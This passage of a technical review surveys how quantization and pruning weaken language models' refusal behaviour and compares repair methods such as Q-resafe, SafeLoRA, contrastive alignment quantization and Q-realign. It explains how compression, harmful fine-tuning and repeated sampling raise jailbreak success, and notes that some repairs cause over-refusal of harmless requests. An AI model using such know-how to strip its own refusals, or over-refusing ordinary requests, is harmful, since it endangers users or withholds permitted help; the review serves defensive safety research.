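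The updates come from two adapter matrices, A and B. A mask M keeps the selected weights and blocks the rest, and the method rounds the result to the build's own format before adding it to the quantized weights Q₀:

Q = Q₀ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

Chen and colleagues varied the share of weights that a repair could change, using a 4-bit Llama build and ordinary chat data. MT-Bench scores the quality of general conversation from 1 to 10:

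| Share of weights updated | Attack success rate | GPU hours | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

The repair works well here, but the results don't fit the idea that safety depends on a small set of weights. The repair had to change 60% of the weights to bring the rate below 2%. Leaving weights alone didn't protect conversation quality either, since MT-Bench was highest when the repair could change all of them. Selecting weights does save time. Q-resafe brought a build made with LLM-QAT to 1.6% in 1.2 GPU hours, while ordinary preference optimization with the same kind of data took 9.6 GPU hours to reach 1.5%. Supervised fine-tuning only reached 12.4%, so the preference loss seems to account for most of the improvement.

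The method works less well with indirectly harmful or harmful examples. The repaired Llama model's attack success rate was still about 13 points above the original's in these cases, though the unrepaired builds' rates had risen by more than 80 points. The method also works less well at very low precision, where the attack success rate after repair was 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits.

For AWQ, Chen and colleagues tested a training-free version that keeps the important weights at 16 bits and rounds the others to 4. Under one setting of the sampling attack, this version complied with 30.6% of requests, compared with 37.1% for ordinary AWQ and 29.8% for the original model. But the method keeps 60% of weights at 16 bits by default, so the average would be 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which loses most of the memory savings of 4-bit quantization.

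### Projecting updates toward a safe subspace

Another kind of repair, which Le (2026) tested on adapters in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, needs no new training. It subtracts a pretrained model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the directions in which alignment moved them. These differences define a subspace. If an adapter update points in a very different direction from that subspace, the repair keeps only the part of the update that lies within it (its projection).

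In two dimensions, suppose alignment moved the weights along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and fine-tuning adds the update (0.5, -0.2). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.5 - 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the projection of the update onto the alignment direction is 0.14 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.084, 0.112). The cosine similarity between the update and its projection is only 0.26, which suggests that most of the update is unrelated to alignment.

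Le fine-tuned adapters on a GPTQ-quantized Llama-2-7B-Chat with 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. The model then complied with 83.65% of harmful requests. A projection method called SafeLoRA reduced this to 0.19%, and a variant that can also remove adapter weights reduced it to zero. The dialogue summarization score barely changed with SafeLoRA (44.39 to 44.07) and fell to 42.88 with the variant.

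This result concerns damage from harmful fine-tuning, not from rounding. The projection leaves the frozen 4-bit weights unchanged, so it can't restore refusals already lost to quantization. Le proposes building a subspace for the quantized weights by converting them back to higher precision, and asks whether the rounding error can be reversed at all. Projection looks useful for people who fine-tune a quantized model, but whether it can help repair damage from quantization is not yet known.

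### What aligning last costs

The most obvious drawback is that every build needs its own training run. Meta's quantization-aware pipeline took about 1,300 GPU hours for the 1B model and 1,600 for the 3B, while SpinQuant took 1.7 and 2.4. This is a small burden for Meta because it added less than 0.4% to the computing time already spent on the full-precision models. It is a much bigger obstacle for a volunteer who publishes five file formats, because weights trained for one format's levels don't necessarily suit another's. Q-resafe needs far less computing time, at 1.2 GPU hours for a 7-billion-parameter model, but each build still needs its own repair and safety tests.

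Getting the data may be harder than getting the computing time. Meta recommends SpinQuant to people without access to the training data, which is often private. A full repeat can also take a lot of data, as with the 20 million samples used for the Polish model. Q-resafe avoids part of this problem by generating its own preference pairs, but it needs suitable prompts and a well-aligned model to answer them.

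Repair can also teach the model to refuse too much, especially if the repair data contains only harmful requests. Q-resafe can cause this more subtly, because it always prefers the original model's reply. When the original wrongly refuses a harmless request and the build answers it, the repair trains the build to refuse. The attack success rate doesn't measure these wrongful refusals, and MT-Bench consists mainly of ordinary requests that few models would refuse. Meta's borderline prompts address the risk directly, but a deployer has to find or write a similar set.

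Finally, others may change the model after the developer's last stage. OpenAI points out that once it has released open weights, determined attackers can fine-tune them to get around refusals, and OpenAI cannot add protections or withdraw access. Well-meaning users also merge open models and convert them to other formats. Aligning last therefore works best when the same organization aligns and serves the model.

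## The case for building alignment into the compression step

Aligning a model after compression repairs refusals that compression has weakened. Some researchers would rather change the compression step so that it does less damage. Most compression methods already have a goal, usually to keep the outputs close to the original model's. These researchers want to add safety behavior to that goal, and similar proposals exist for merging.

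### What reconstruction error leaves out

Quantization methods such as GPTQ work through a model layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and inputs X from the calibration data, they look for a rounded version with a low reconstruction error:

E = ‖WX - Q(W)Q(X)‖²

Here Q denotes rounding, and methods that keep the activations at full precision don't round X. Suppose a layer's correct output for some request is (1.0, 2.0), and the first number reflects how strongly the model leans toward refusing. One rounding gives (1.0, 1.8) and another gives (0.8, 2.0). Both have a squared error of 0.04, so the method scores them equally, even though (0.8, 2.0) weakens the refusal signal.

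In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude that the quantization objective is incomplete. They say the same of perplexity, since a compressed model can predict ordinary text well and still refuse less often than it did before compression. Kadadekar found nine such models, whose text quality held up while their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

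The size of the error is also a poor guide to its effect on refusal. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* replaced the rounding errors of two 3-billion-parameter models with shuffled or random errors of the same size. On average, these replacements had almost no effect on compliance. The real errors made one model comply about 6 points more often and the other about 10 points less often, in different tests. A method that only limits the size of the error therefore has little control over refusal.

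However, better reconstruction also protects refusal, because a compressed model with no reconstruction error would refuse exactly as the original does. The choice of objective matters only for the error that remains, which is usually small at 8 bits but can be large at 4 bits, especially if the activations are rounded too.

Wee and colleagues also object to repairing a build after compression, as Q-resafe does. They argue that a repair needs extra curated data and leaves the cause of the damage in place. They add that Q-resafe covers only the weights and loses efficiency by keeping some of them at higher precision. The efficiency objection is fair for the version that works with AWQ, but less so for the main version, which keeps the build's own format.

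### Contrastive Alignment Quantization

Wee and colleagues propose an alternative that uses two full-precision models as references, the aligned original and the pretrained model it came from. The method steers the compressed model toward the aligned model and away from the pretrained one.

The weights stay frozen throughout. The method builds on OSTQuant, an existing technique that inserts a matrix T and its inverse into the calculation:

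WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

At full precision, T and its inverse cancel out. But rounding WT and T⁻¹X produces different errors from rounding W and X, so choosing T amounts to choosing among rounding errors. OSTQuant chooses T to keep the build's probabilities close to the original's. Wee and colleagues replace that goal with

L = KL(a‖q) - α KL(b‖q)

where a, b and q are the next-token probabilities of the aligned model, the pretrained model and the build. The KL(a‖q) term covers only the 500 tokens that the aligned model considers most likely. The KL(b‖q) term covers the 500 tokens on which the aligned and pretrained models differ most. The method rescales the probabilities in each set to add up to 1, and GPTQ does the final rounding.

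Suppose the aligned model begins a refusal with probability 0.9, the pretrained model with 0.2 and the build with 0.6. With α = 0.75, the value that Wee and colleagues use, the loss is 0.23 - 0.75 × 0.33 = -0.02. It falls to -1.02 if the build's probability rises to 0.9, and to -1.41 at 0.95, so the loss can favor a build that refuses more than the aligned model. Wee and colleagues state in their appendix that a simpler form of this loss is lowest when the build matches the aligned model exactly, but the same example shows that this is wrong.

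The choice of T and the restriction to 500 tokens both limit how far a build can move in practice. With α = 1, perplexity was 8.43 with the token restriction and rose above 69,000 without it.

The method calibrates on 128 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rather than on safety data. It therefore relies on alignment training having changed how the model predicts ordinary text. One advantage is that the calibration data can't leak examples from the safety test.

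Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits, which is harsher than the weight-only formats common on laptops. Their main test is SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, privacy and physical health (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Pretrained | Aligned original | GPTQ | OSTQuant | Contrastive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
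| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 36.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 61.9 | 69.4 | 36.9 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Most of the improvement over GPTQ comes from better reconstruction. On Llama 3.1 8B, OSTQuant gains 20.9 points over GPTQ. The contrastive loss adds another 2.6 points on that model and less than one point on the other two. The GPTQ builds had lost most of their general ability, so their low scores are weak evidence about safety in particular.

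A more controlled test kept the OSTQuant framework and changed only the loss. On Llama 3.1 8B, minimizing the squared error gave the most accurate reconstruction but the lowest SafetyBench score, 57.2%. Minimizing the KL divergence from the original model, the objective that Google and Nvidia use for much longer training runs, gave 58.0%. The contrastive loss gave 60.1%, with a larger reconstruction error than either of the others.

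This is the best evidence for the argument about reconstruction error, but the true advantage may be smaller because Wee and colleagues compared settings using the same model and benchmark, and the scores don't follow a steady trend. For example, the build scored 58.1% with α = 0.5, 60.1% with 0.75 and 59.0% with 1.

Building alignment into quantization adds little time and loses little general accuracy. Quantizing Llama 2 7B this way took 26 minutes on an A100 graphics chip, compared with about 22 for OSTQuant. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks was 0.2 points higher than OSTQuant's on Llama 3.1 8B, but 1.1 points lower on Llama 2 7B and 0.6 points lower on Qwen2 7B.

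SafetyBench mostly tests whether a model knows what is safe. A model can pick the right answer about poisons and still explain how to make them. Wee and colleagues measured compliance with AdvBench requests only on Qwen2 7B, where their build did better than the other quantized builds. They did not test weight-only quantization, so it is unclear whether the method would help the GGUF and AWQ files that most people download.

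### Restoring refusal with Q-realign

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song et al., 2026) uses quantization to repair damage that fine-tuning does to a model's alignment. Suppose a company fine-tunes an aligned model and it then refuses less often, perhaps because harmful examples slipped into the data. Many existing defenses would require the company to change or repeat the fine-tuning. Q-realign instead makes the repair during the quantization the company already planned to do.

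The method first needs a record of how the aligned model told harmful requests from harmless ones. Tan and colleagues took 500 requests of each kind, ran them through the model as it was before fine-tuning, and averaged the activations over the tokens of each request. For every layer they trained a probe, a simple classifier that computes a score

s = w·h + b

from the averaged activations h. A high score means that the request looks harmful. The probes were more than 90% accurate in every layer. Fine-tuning moved harmful and harmless requests closer together in the activations, and the model refused less.

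Quantization then learns how to scale the activations against the weights and where to clip extreme weights. For harmless requests, it minimizes the usual reconstruction error. For harmful ones, it minimizes

λ log(1 + exp(-s))

where s comes from the quantized activations and λ sets the strength of the repair. If a harmful request has a score of -1, the logarithm is 1.31, and it falls to 0.13 if the score rises to 2. Harmless requests therefore stay roughly where they were, while harmful ones move back toward the region in which the aligned model refused them. The calibration set has 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, and it doesn't need any model answers to the harmful ones.

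By default, Q-realign keeps weights and activations at 8 bits. Rounding at that precision changes little, so the learned clipping probably accounts for much of the method's effect.

Tan and colleagues tested it on three models that they had fine-tuned on general instructions, with harmful examples making up 10% of the data. They measured compliance on AdvBench and general knowledge on MMLU (in percent):

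| Model | Compliance after fine-tuning | With the best other defense | With Q-realign | MMLU, fine-tuned | MMLU, Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 44.2 | 15.0 | 8.7 | 48.3 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 68.8 | 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 | 11.7 | 5.8 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

The improvement is large, though MMLU accuracy falls by 0.5 to 2.3 points. SafeLoRA, the projection method that nearly eliminated harmful compliance in Le's experiment, only reduced the Llama model's rate to 34.0% here. How well such repairs work evidently depends a lot on how the fine-tuning was done.

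The calibration requests come from BeaverTails, not AdvBench, so the repair carries over to new requests. However, both collections consist largely of undisguised requests, and Tan and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They report repairing a 7-billion-parameter model in under 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. On an older A6000, the repair took 1.4 hours and used 7 GB of memory.

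Q-realign works less well at lower precision. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the Llama model complied with 13.6% of harmful requests. With both at 4 bits, the rate dropped to 2.9%, but only because the model had stopped working properly. Its MMLU accuracy was 28.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Calibrating on only harmful requests also gave a very low compliance rate and incoherent replies. When the calibration set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the model wrote normally but complied with 15.8%.

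### Alignment-Aware Probe Pruning

While the model is running, a pruning method can select which parts of the network to protect. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (Patel, Gervacio and colleagues, 2025) adapts Probe Pruning, which skips different channels (columns of a weight matrix) for different batches of requests. The full model must remain available, so this saves computing time but doesn't make the file smaller.

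Patel and colleagues first record how active each channel is on general web text and on harmless and harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. When new requests arrive, the method runs a small selection of their activations a few layers ahead. It then compares the resulting pattern p with the recorded patterns, using KL(p‖harmful) and KL(p‖harmless). If p is closer to the harmful pattern, the method protects the channels that were most active on harmful prompts. (The formula in the paper has the comparison the wrong way round, but the diagram gives the intended direction.)

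In a layer with 1,000 channels, a pruning ratio of 0.3 leaves 700. If the requests look harmful, 300 of those 700 are the protected channels, and the other 400 are the channels with the highest scores. The scores combine the size of the weights with the size of their inputs, much as Wanda's do. If the requests look harmless, the 700 channels with the highest scores remain.

This assumes that the channels most active on harmful prompts include those that produce refusals. Some of the active channels may instead represent the harmful subject, and Patel and colleagues don't separate the two kinds.

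On Llama-2-7B-Chat with a pruning ratio of 0.3, the refusal rate was 57% with the new method and 38% with ordinary Probe Pruning. The false acceptance rate, the share of prompts that the model wrongly answers, was 21.6% against 35.3% in the paper's text but 25.4% against 31.3% in its table. The improvement is therefore either 14 points or 6, and even by the better figure the pruned model wrongly answered more than a fifth of the prompts. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the false acceptance rate was 9.2% against 16.9%. The paper treats the unpruned model as perfect, so these figures measure how far the pruned model departs from the original, not how safe the original was.

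The test prompts were new, but they also came from WildJailbreak, so harmful requests in another style might not trigger the protection. The tests used batches of 20 prompts. If the method averages activity over a batch, one harmful request among 19 harmless ones could go undetected. Patel and colleagues report no scores for general abilities such as mathematics or knowledge, so the effect on usefulness is unknown.

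### Over-refusal and the missing comparison

None of these three papers reports a separate over-refusal rate. This is a particular concern for Q-realign, whose probes learn from clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, so a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix could be classified as harmful. Patel and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also measured how accurately the pruned models distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.1%, which suggests that the method doesn't simply refuse everything.

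The papers also leave out the most relevant alternative, compressing the model in the usual way and then realigning it. Wee and colleagues compare their method with other quantization methods, Tan and colleagues with defenses applied during or after fine-tuning, and Patel and colleagues with ordinary and random pruning. Their results support including safety in compression over ignoring it, but they can't show that this works better than realigning the model afterward. Realigning afterward isn't necessarily slower either, since Q-resafe took about as long as Q-realign on the A6000.

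### Calibration data as the simplest place to intervene

A developer can influence what compression preserves without writing a new loss, by choosing the calibration texts that supply the inputs X in the formula for reconstruction error. If 16 of 128 equally long samples are harmful requests followed by the original model's refusals, they make up an eighth of the data GPTQ uses to measure its error. Choosing the texts this way requires no extra training and no pretrained reference model, so a volunteer who publishes quantized files could do it. It also carries less risk of over-refusal than the contrastive loss, because the target is still the original model's output.

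The choice of calibration texts seems to matter more when weights have fewer bits. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) compared web text with nonsensical text, using GPTQ and AWQ with 4-bit weights, and concluded that the choice matters less for newer models. *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (2026) found that, at 2 bits, a calibration method called FragCal raised average accuracy by 0.9 to 2.9 points over generic text in four 7-billion-parameter models, recovering 11% to 28% of the accuracy lost to quantization. Both papers measured general ability, which may be less sensitive to the choice of texts than refusal is.

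There is less evidence on safety. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated GPTQ and AWQ quantization using 1,000 worked mathematics solutions as calibration data instead of web text. This helped slightly but left the main safety findings unchanged. Mathematics solutions contain no more refusals than web text does, so the experiment didn't test safety-specific calibration.

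Chen and colleagues found far larger differences with methods that train on the examples instead of only measuring errors on them. They classify AWQ as needing no dataset and do not vary its calibration texts. None of these experiments measures the refusal rate after adding refusals to the calibration data of GPTQ or AWQ, so this simplest intervention is plausible but unproven. The same question applies to the ordinary calibration data for pruning.

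Safety data can also help decide which weights to round. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, give each weight a safety score

S = I_safe - β I_gen

where I_safe is the weight's average squared gradient on AdvBench and I_gen is the same for general instructions. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-ranking weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4. With β = 1, a weight with a gradient of 0.3 on every safety example and 0.1 on every general one scores 0.09 - 0.01 = 0.08. A weight with a gradient of 0.4 on both kinds scores zero, although it affects safety more. The method could therefore round weights that refusal shares with other skills.

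Al Hakim and colleagues report that this protection reduces the loss of safety and fairness without retraining. Like Q-resafe's version for AWQ, it loses some of the memory savings.

Some systems also quantize the key-value cache, the stored results that save a model from reprocessing earlier tokens. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) calibrates this step with safety prompts drawn from a set of 63 harmful requests, jailbreaks and attempts to extract private information. It also checks for over-refusal with a separate set of 450 prompts, a test the three main methods lack.

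## Does quantization weaken refusal?

All three answers assume that compression puts refusal at risk, but researchers disagree about how large that risk is for quantization. Chen and colleagues conclude that every method they tested makes models less safe, and Kadadekar found 4-bit builds that refused up to 68 percentage points less often than their originals. But *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) compared nine models with their 4-bit AWQ builds and found that the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of them.

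Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, also found little change. They rounded models to 4 bits in the NF4 format and gave them 313 clearly forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark (in percent):

| Model | Refusals, original | Refusals, 4-bit | Harmful replies, original | Harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.3 | 40.3 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 72.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
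| Qwen3-8B | 75.4 | 78.9 | 6.7 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.8 | 96.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

All four models refused slightly more often after quantization, though the largest rise was only 11 replies. Over-refusal on 320 harmless prompts changed by at most one point.

The safest method also differs between models. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) selected 1,067 questions that a model would probably decline and had a judge model count the safe replies. QUIK, which leaves the most sensitive parts of the weights unrounded, was the best 4-bit method on Llama 3.1 8B, with 93.3% safe replies compared with 93.1% for the unquantized model. On Mistral 7B it was the worst, with 76.4% compared with 84.8%. AWQ lowered the share of safe replies by 3.6 percentage points on Llama and 1.7 on Mistral.

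Very low precision did more damage, but some of that damage was incoherence. Human assessors rated 90.6% of the original Llama model's replies safe, compared with 78.8% for a 2-bit build. Unsafe replies made up about half of the drop, and gibberish or repeated text made up most of the rest.

### Builds that kept their quality but lost refusals

Kadadekar's audit found the largest losses. It covers 45 quantized builds and six reference versions of six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each of these 51 versions answered up to 735 prompts on ordinary tasks, such as summarization and programming, and 468 on safety. One quality measure was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a reply with that of a reference answer.

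Kadadekar looked for builds that a quality check would approve even though they had become less safe. A build counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while its refusal rate fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth, Mistral-7B in the Q2_K format, narrowly missed the quality limit (changes in percentage points):

| Model | Format | Quality (BERTScore) | Refusal rate |
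|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | -68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | -61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | -55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | -0.83 | -22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | -20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | -1.46 | -15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | -13.64 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | -0.26 | -12.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | -12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K (near miss) | -2.12 | -11.36 |

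Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds are among the nine. Two others, both of Qwen2.5-1.5B, lost both quality and safety, so a quality check would have caught them. The remaining two, both of Qwen2.5-7B, avoided serious damage.

The GGUF formats did much better down to about 4 bits. A judge model, Gemma 3 12B, labeled the replies, and the largest change in its refusal rate, in either direction, was:

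| Format | Number of builds | Largest change in judged refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.60 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.82 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.73 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.18 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.36 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.82 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.36 |

By this measure, Q4_K_M changed refusal about as little as 8-bit rounding did. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after cross-checking the other safety results, and advises against treating the format as safe for every model.

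The two tables use different measures. The worst GPTQ build lost 68 points in the first table, but no GPTQ build changed by more than 51 in the second. The larger figure seems to come from keyword patterns. The damaged builds tended to write longer refusals with more varied openings, which keyword matching misses, so part of the 68 points may be measurement error. One of the nine builds is doubtful for the same reason. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S build changed by even 10 points. Kadadekar reports that using a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not change the category of any of the ten builds. By either measure, the worst losses are far too large to be noise.

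### Why quality scores and internal measurements missed the damage

Kadadekar correlated each quality measure with each safety measure across the builds of each model. Each of the 36 correlations was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore and refusal, for example, rose and fell together in three models and moved in opposite directions in the other three. A developer therefore can't pick a quality threshold that protects refusal in every model. A developer who approved builds whenever quality held up would have approved the worst build in the study.

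This makes sense, because summarizing an article or writing a program doesn't normally require a refusal. The multiple-choice SafetyBench has the same weakness. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B from which someone had deliberately removed refusal. It scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original, but human assessors rated only 58.7% of its own replies safe.

Kadadekar also compared the direction that largely controls refusal in each AWQ and GPTQ build with the same direction in the original model. The cosine similarity was above 0.97 in every build, an angle of at most 14 degrees. The direction therefore hardly changed, but this similarity doesn't measure how far a particular request's activation lies along it. If a model refuses whenever that activation exceeds 1.0, a request that scores 1.1 in the original and 0.9 in the build would no longer be refused,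 even with an identical direction.

Two other measurements, the uncertainty of the first token and the calibration of the model's confidence, also failed to separate damaged builds from sound ones. In a fourth measurement, the neurons that respond most differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as the others. But this happened in sound builds too, so developers can't use it to identify the dangerous ones.

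Prosvirnin and colleagues are more optimistic about internal measurements. They estimate which words a model's internal state favors just before it replies, and compare harmful requests with harmless ones. In the three ordinary Qwen3 models, 4-bit rounding shifted words associated with compliance toward harmful requests by 0.04 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The replies did not become more harmful, but Prosvirnin and colleagues see the shift as an early sign of weakness. They could be right, though Kadadekar's results are a reason to doubt that such signals predict behavior.

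The wording of the refusals was a better guide. Kadadekar combined four features, including the share of refusals with a unique opening and their average length, into a score that flagged all ten suspect builds and left 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. The score needs recalibration for other models because Kadadekar tuned it on these builds. It also requires replies to harmful requests, which a developer could use to measure refusal directly.

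### Many changed replies, little change in the rate

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their quantized builds on the same prompts, to separate churn from shift. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeated runs of the same weights gave identical text. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

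One test used 562 harmful requests for which a reply had already begun to comply. It measures how easily a model can still turn back toward refusal. An 8-bit build serves as the baseline, since 8-bit rounding hardly affects how well a model predicts text. A judge model labeled the replies, and a positive shift means more harmful ones:

| Model | 8-bit churn | 8-bit shift | 4-bit churn | 4-bit shift |
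|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 | 18.0% | +6.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | -1.2 | 18.5% | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | -1.2 | 8.0% | -1.6 |

Even at 8 bits, up to a tenth of the labels changed. In the 4-bit Llama build, 104 labels changed, 52 in each direction, so the overall harmful rate stayed the same. In the 4-bit Qwen2.5 build, 101 labels changed, but 68 became harmful and only 33 became harmless. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if changes in both directions were equally probable. Judged only by the number of changed labels, the two builds would seem equally damaged.

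*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) finds the same thing outside refusal, in reward models, which score replies during alignment training. One 4-bit build changed 3.99% of its decisions, but its accuracy moved by only 0.03 points because newly correct and newly wrong decisions almost canceled out.

Churn should also be compared with the ordinary randomness of chatbots. Most deployed systems pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can respond differently to the same prompt. When Kaya sampled the original Qwen2.5 model twice, the labels differed on 15.1% of prompts, compared with 18.1% between the original and its 4-bit build. For Llama the figures were 18.9% and 19.4%, so the 4-bit build differed from the original about as often as two runs of the original differed from each other.

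*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measures this randomness in four unquantized models on 876 prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose labels changed rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Average compliance across the four models was lowest at temperature 1, perhaps because the replies became less coherent.

Prasad and Pal tested quantization and temperature together, in 161 combinations with about 322,000 replies. For vulnerable models, the share of unstable decisions reached 53% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Quantization and temperature mostly did not amplify each other's effects. Sampling may still help an attacker more than the average success rate reflects, because an attacker can try again. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds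 is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

### Opposite shifts in two small models

Kaya found two reliable shifts under 4-bit quantization, one toward harmful replies and one away from them. In the first, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, by the judge's labels, when the reply had already begun to comply. Kaya also labeled 400 pairs of replies by hand without seeing which build wrote each reply. By these labels, the rise was much larger, at 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4.

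The gap probably arose because replies were cut off at 128 tokens, a limit that 85% of the 4-bit Qwen replies reached. Many began with something like a refusal, started to comply and then broke off. The judge usually counted a reply as compliant only if it contained the harmful content itself, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Both sets of labels show an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain, and Kaya was the only human annotator.

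The second shift appeared when the models began their own replies to 400 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% and the 4-bit build with 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points with an interval from 6.2 to 14.0. The 8-bit build showed no significant change.

Quantization seems to have made the Llama model more sensitive to the style of jailbreaks, which doesn't mean it got better at recognizing harm. Its refusals of harmless requests written in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusals of ordinary safe prompts from XSTest stayed level. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style requests in advance, so it needs confirmation.

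By contrast, Qwen3-4B's refusals on the same lookalikes fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. Its compliance with jailbreaks had risen by 10.0 points on an earlier set of 200 prompts, which alone would have suggested a large loss of safety. On the 400 new prompts, compliance rose by only 3.8 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

A general loss of ability doesn't explain these shifts. Kaya measured how much worse each build predicted the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Of the three models, Llama lost the least at 4 bits but had the largest shift on jailbreaks. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B predicted text worse than any other working build of that model, yet it was no more likely to continue a harmful reply.

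### Mirrored, shuffled and scaled rounding errors

One possible explanation is that refusal is delicate, and any disturbance as large as 4-bit rounding would push a given model in the same direction. Kaya tested this by adding artificial errors to the original weights, W. The 4-bit build has weights W + E, where E is the real rounding error.

A weight of 0.12 that rounds to 0.10 has an error of -0.02. The mirrored version reverses the sign of the error and gives 0.14. The half-size version gives 0.11 and the double-size version gives 0.08. The shuffled version moves the error to another weight in the same group of 64, and the Gaussian version replaces the errors with random numbers of the same overall size. If only the size of the errors mattered, the mirrored, shuffled and Gaussian versions should shift refusal about as much as real rounding, and in the same direction.

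They did not (shifts in harmful replies or compliance, in points):

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Real error added at full precision | +4.8 | -10.7 |
| Mirrored error | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors (three versions) | +2.7, -1.8, +0.9 | -7.3, -1.0, -6.0 |
| Gaussian errors (three versions) | +2.0, +1.1, -2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
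| Half the real error | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | -17.8 |

The six shuffled and Gaussian versions average +0.4 points for Qwen and -1.1 for Llama, both close to zero. Reversing the real error reversed the estimated shift, and scaling the error up or down changed the shift almost in proportion. Neither mirrored version on its own differs significantly from the original, but both differ clearly from the real build.

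Comparing the real and mirrored errors also separates the effect of the error's direction from the effect of its size. Half the difference between their shifts, 4.6 points for Qwen and -7.0 for Llama, is the part that changes sign with the error. Half their sum, 1.6 points for Qwen and -3.3 for Llama, is the part that stays the same. Most of each shift therefore depends on which weights rounding moved and in which direction.

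The conclusion is weaker for Llama than for Qwen. Two of Llama's three shuffled errors also lowered compliance, by 6.0 and 7.3 points, so part of its shift may be a general reaction to disturbance. Six random versions are too few to measure this well, but they show that a single random error can change compliance by several points, even if the average over many is close to zero.

Other quantization methods make different rounding errors, so they should produce different shifts. Kaya found this too:

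| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | 4.50 | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | -5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | -0.7 | -16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | -1.2 | +2.5 |

Q4_K_M did not significantly shift either model. Its extra bits don't explain this for Qwen, because the default format with smaller groups also uses 5.00 bits per weight and still shifted the model by 4.1 points.

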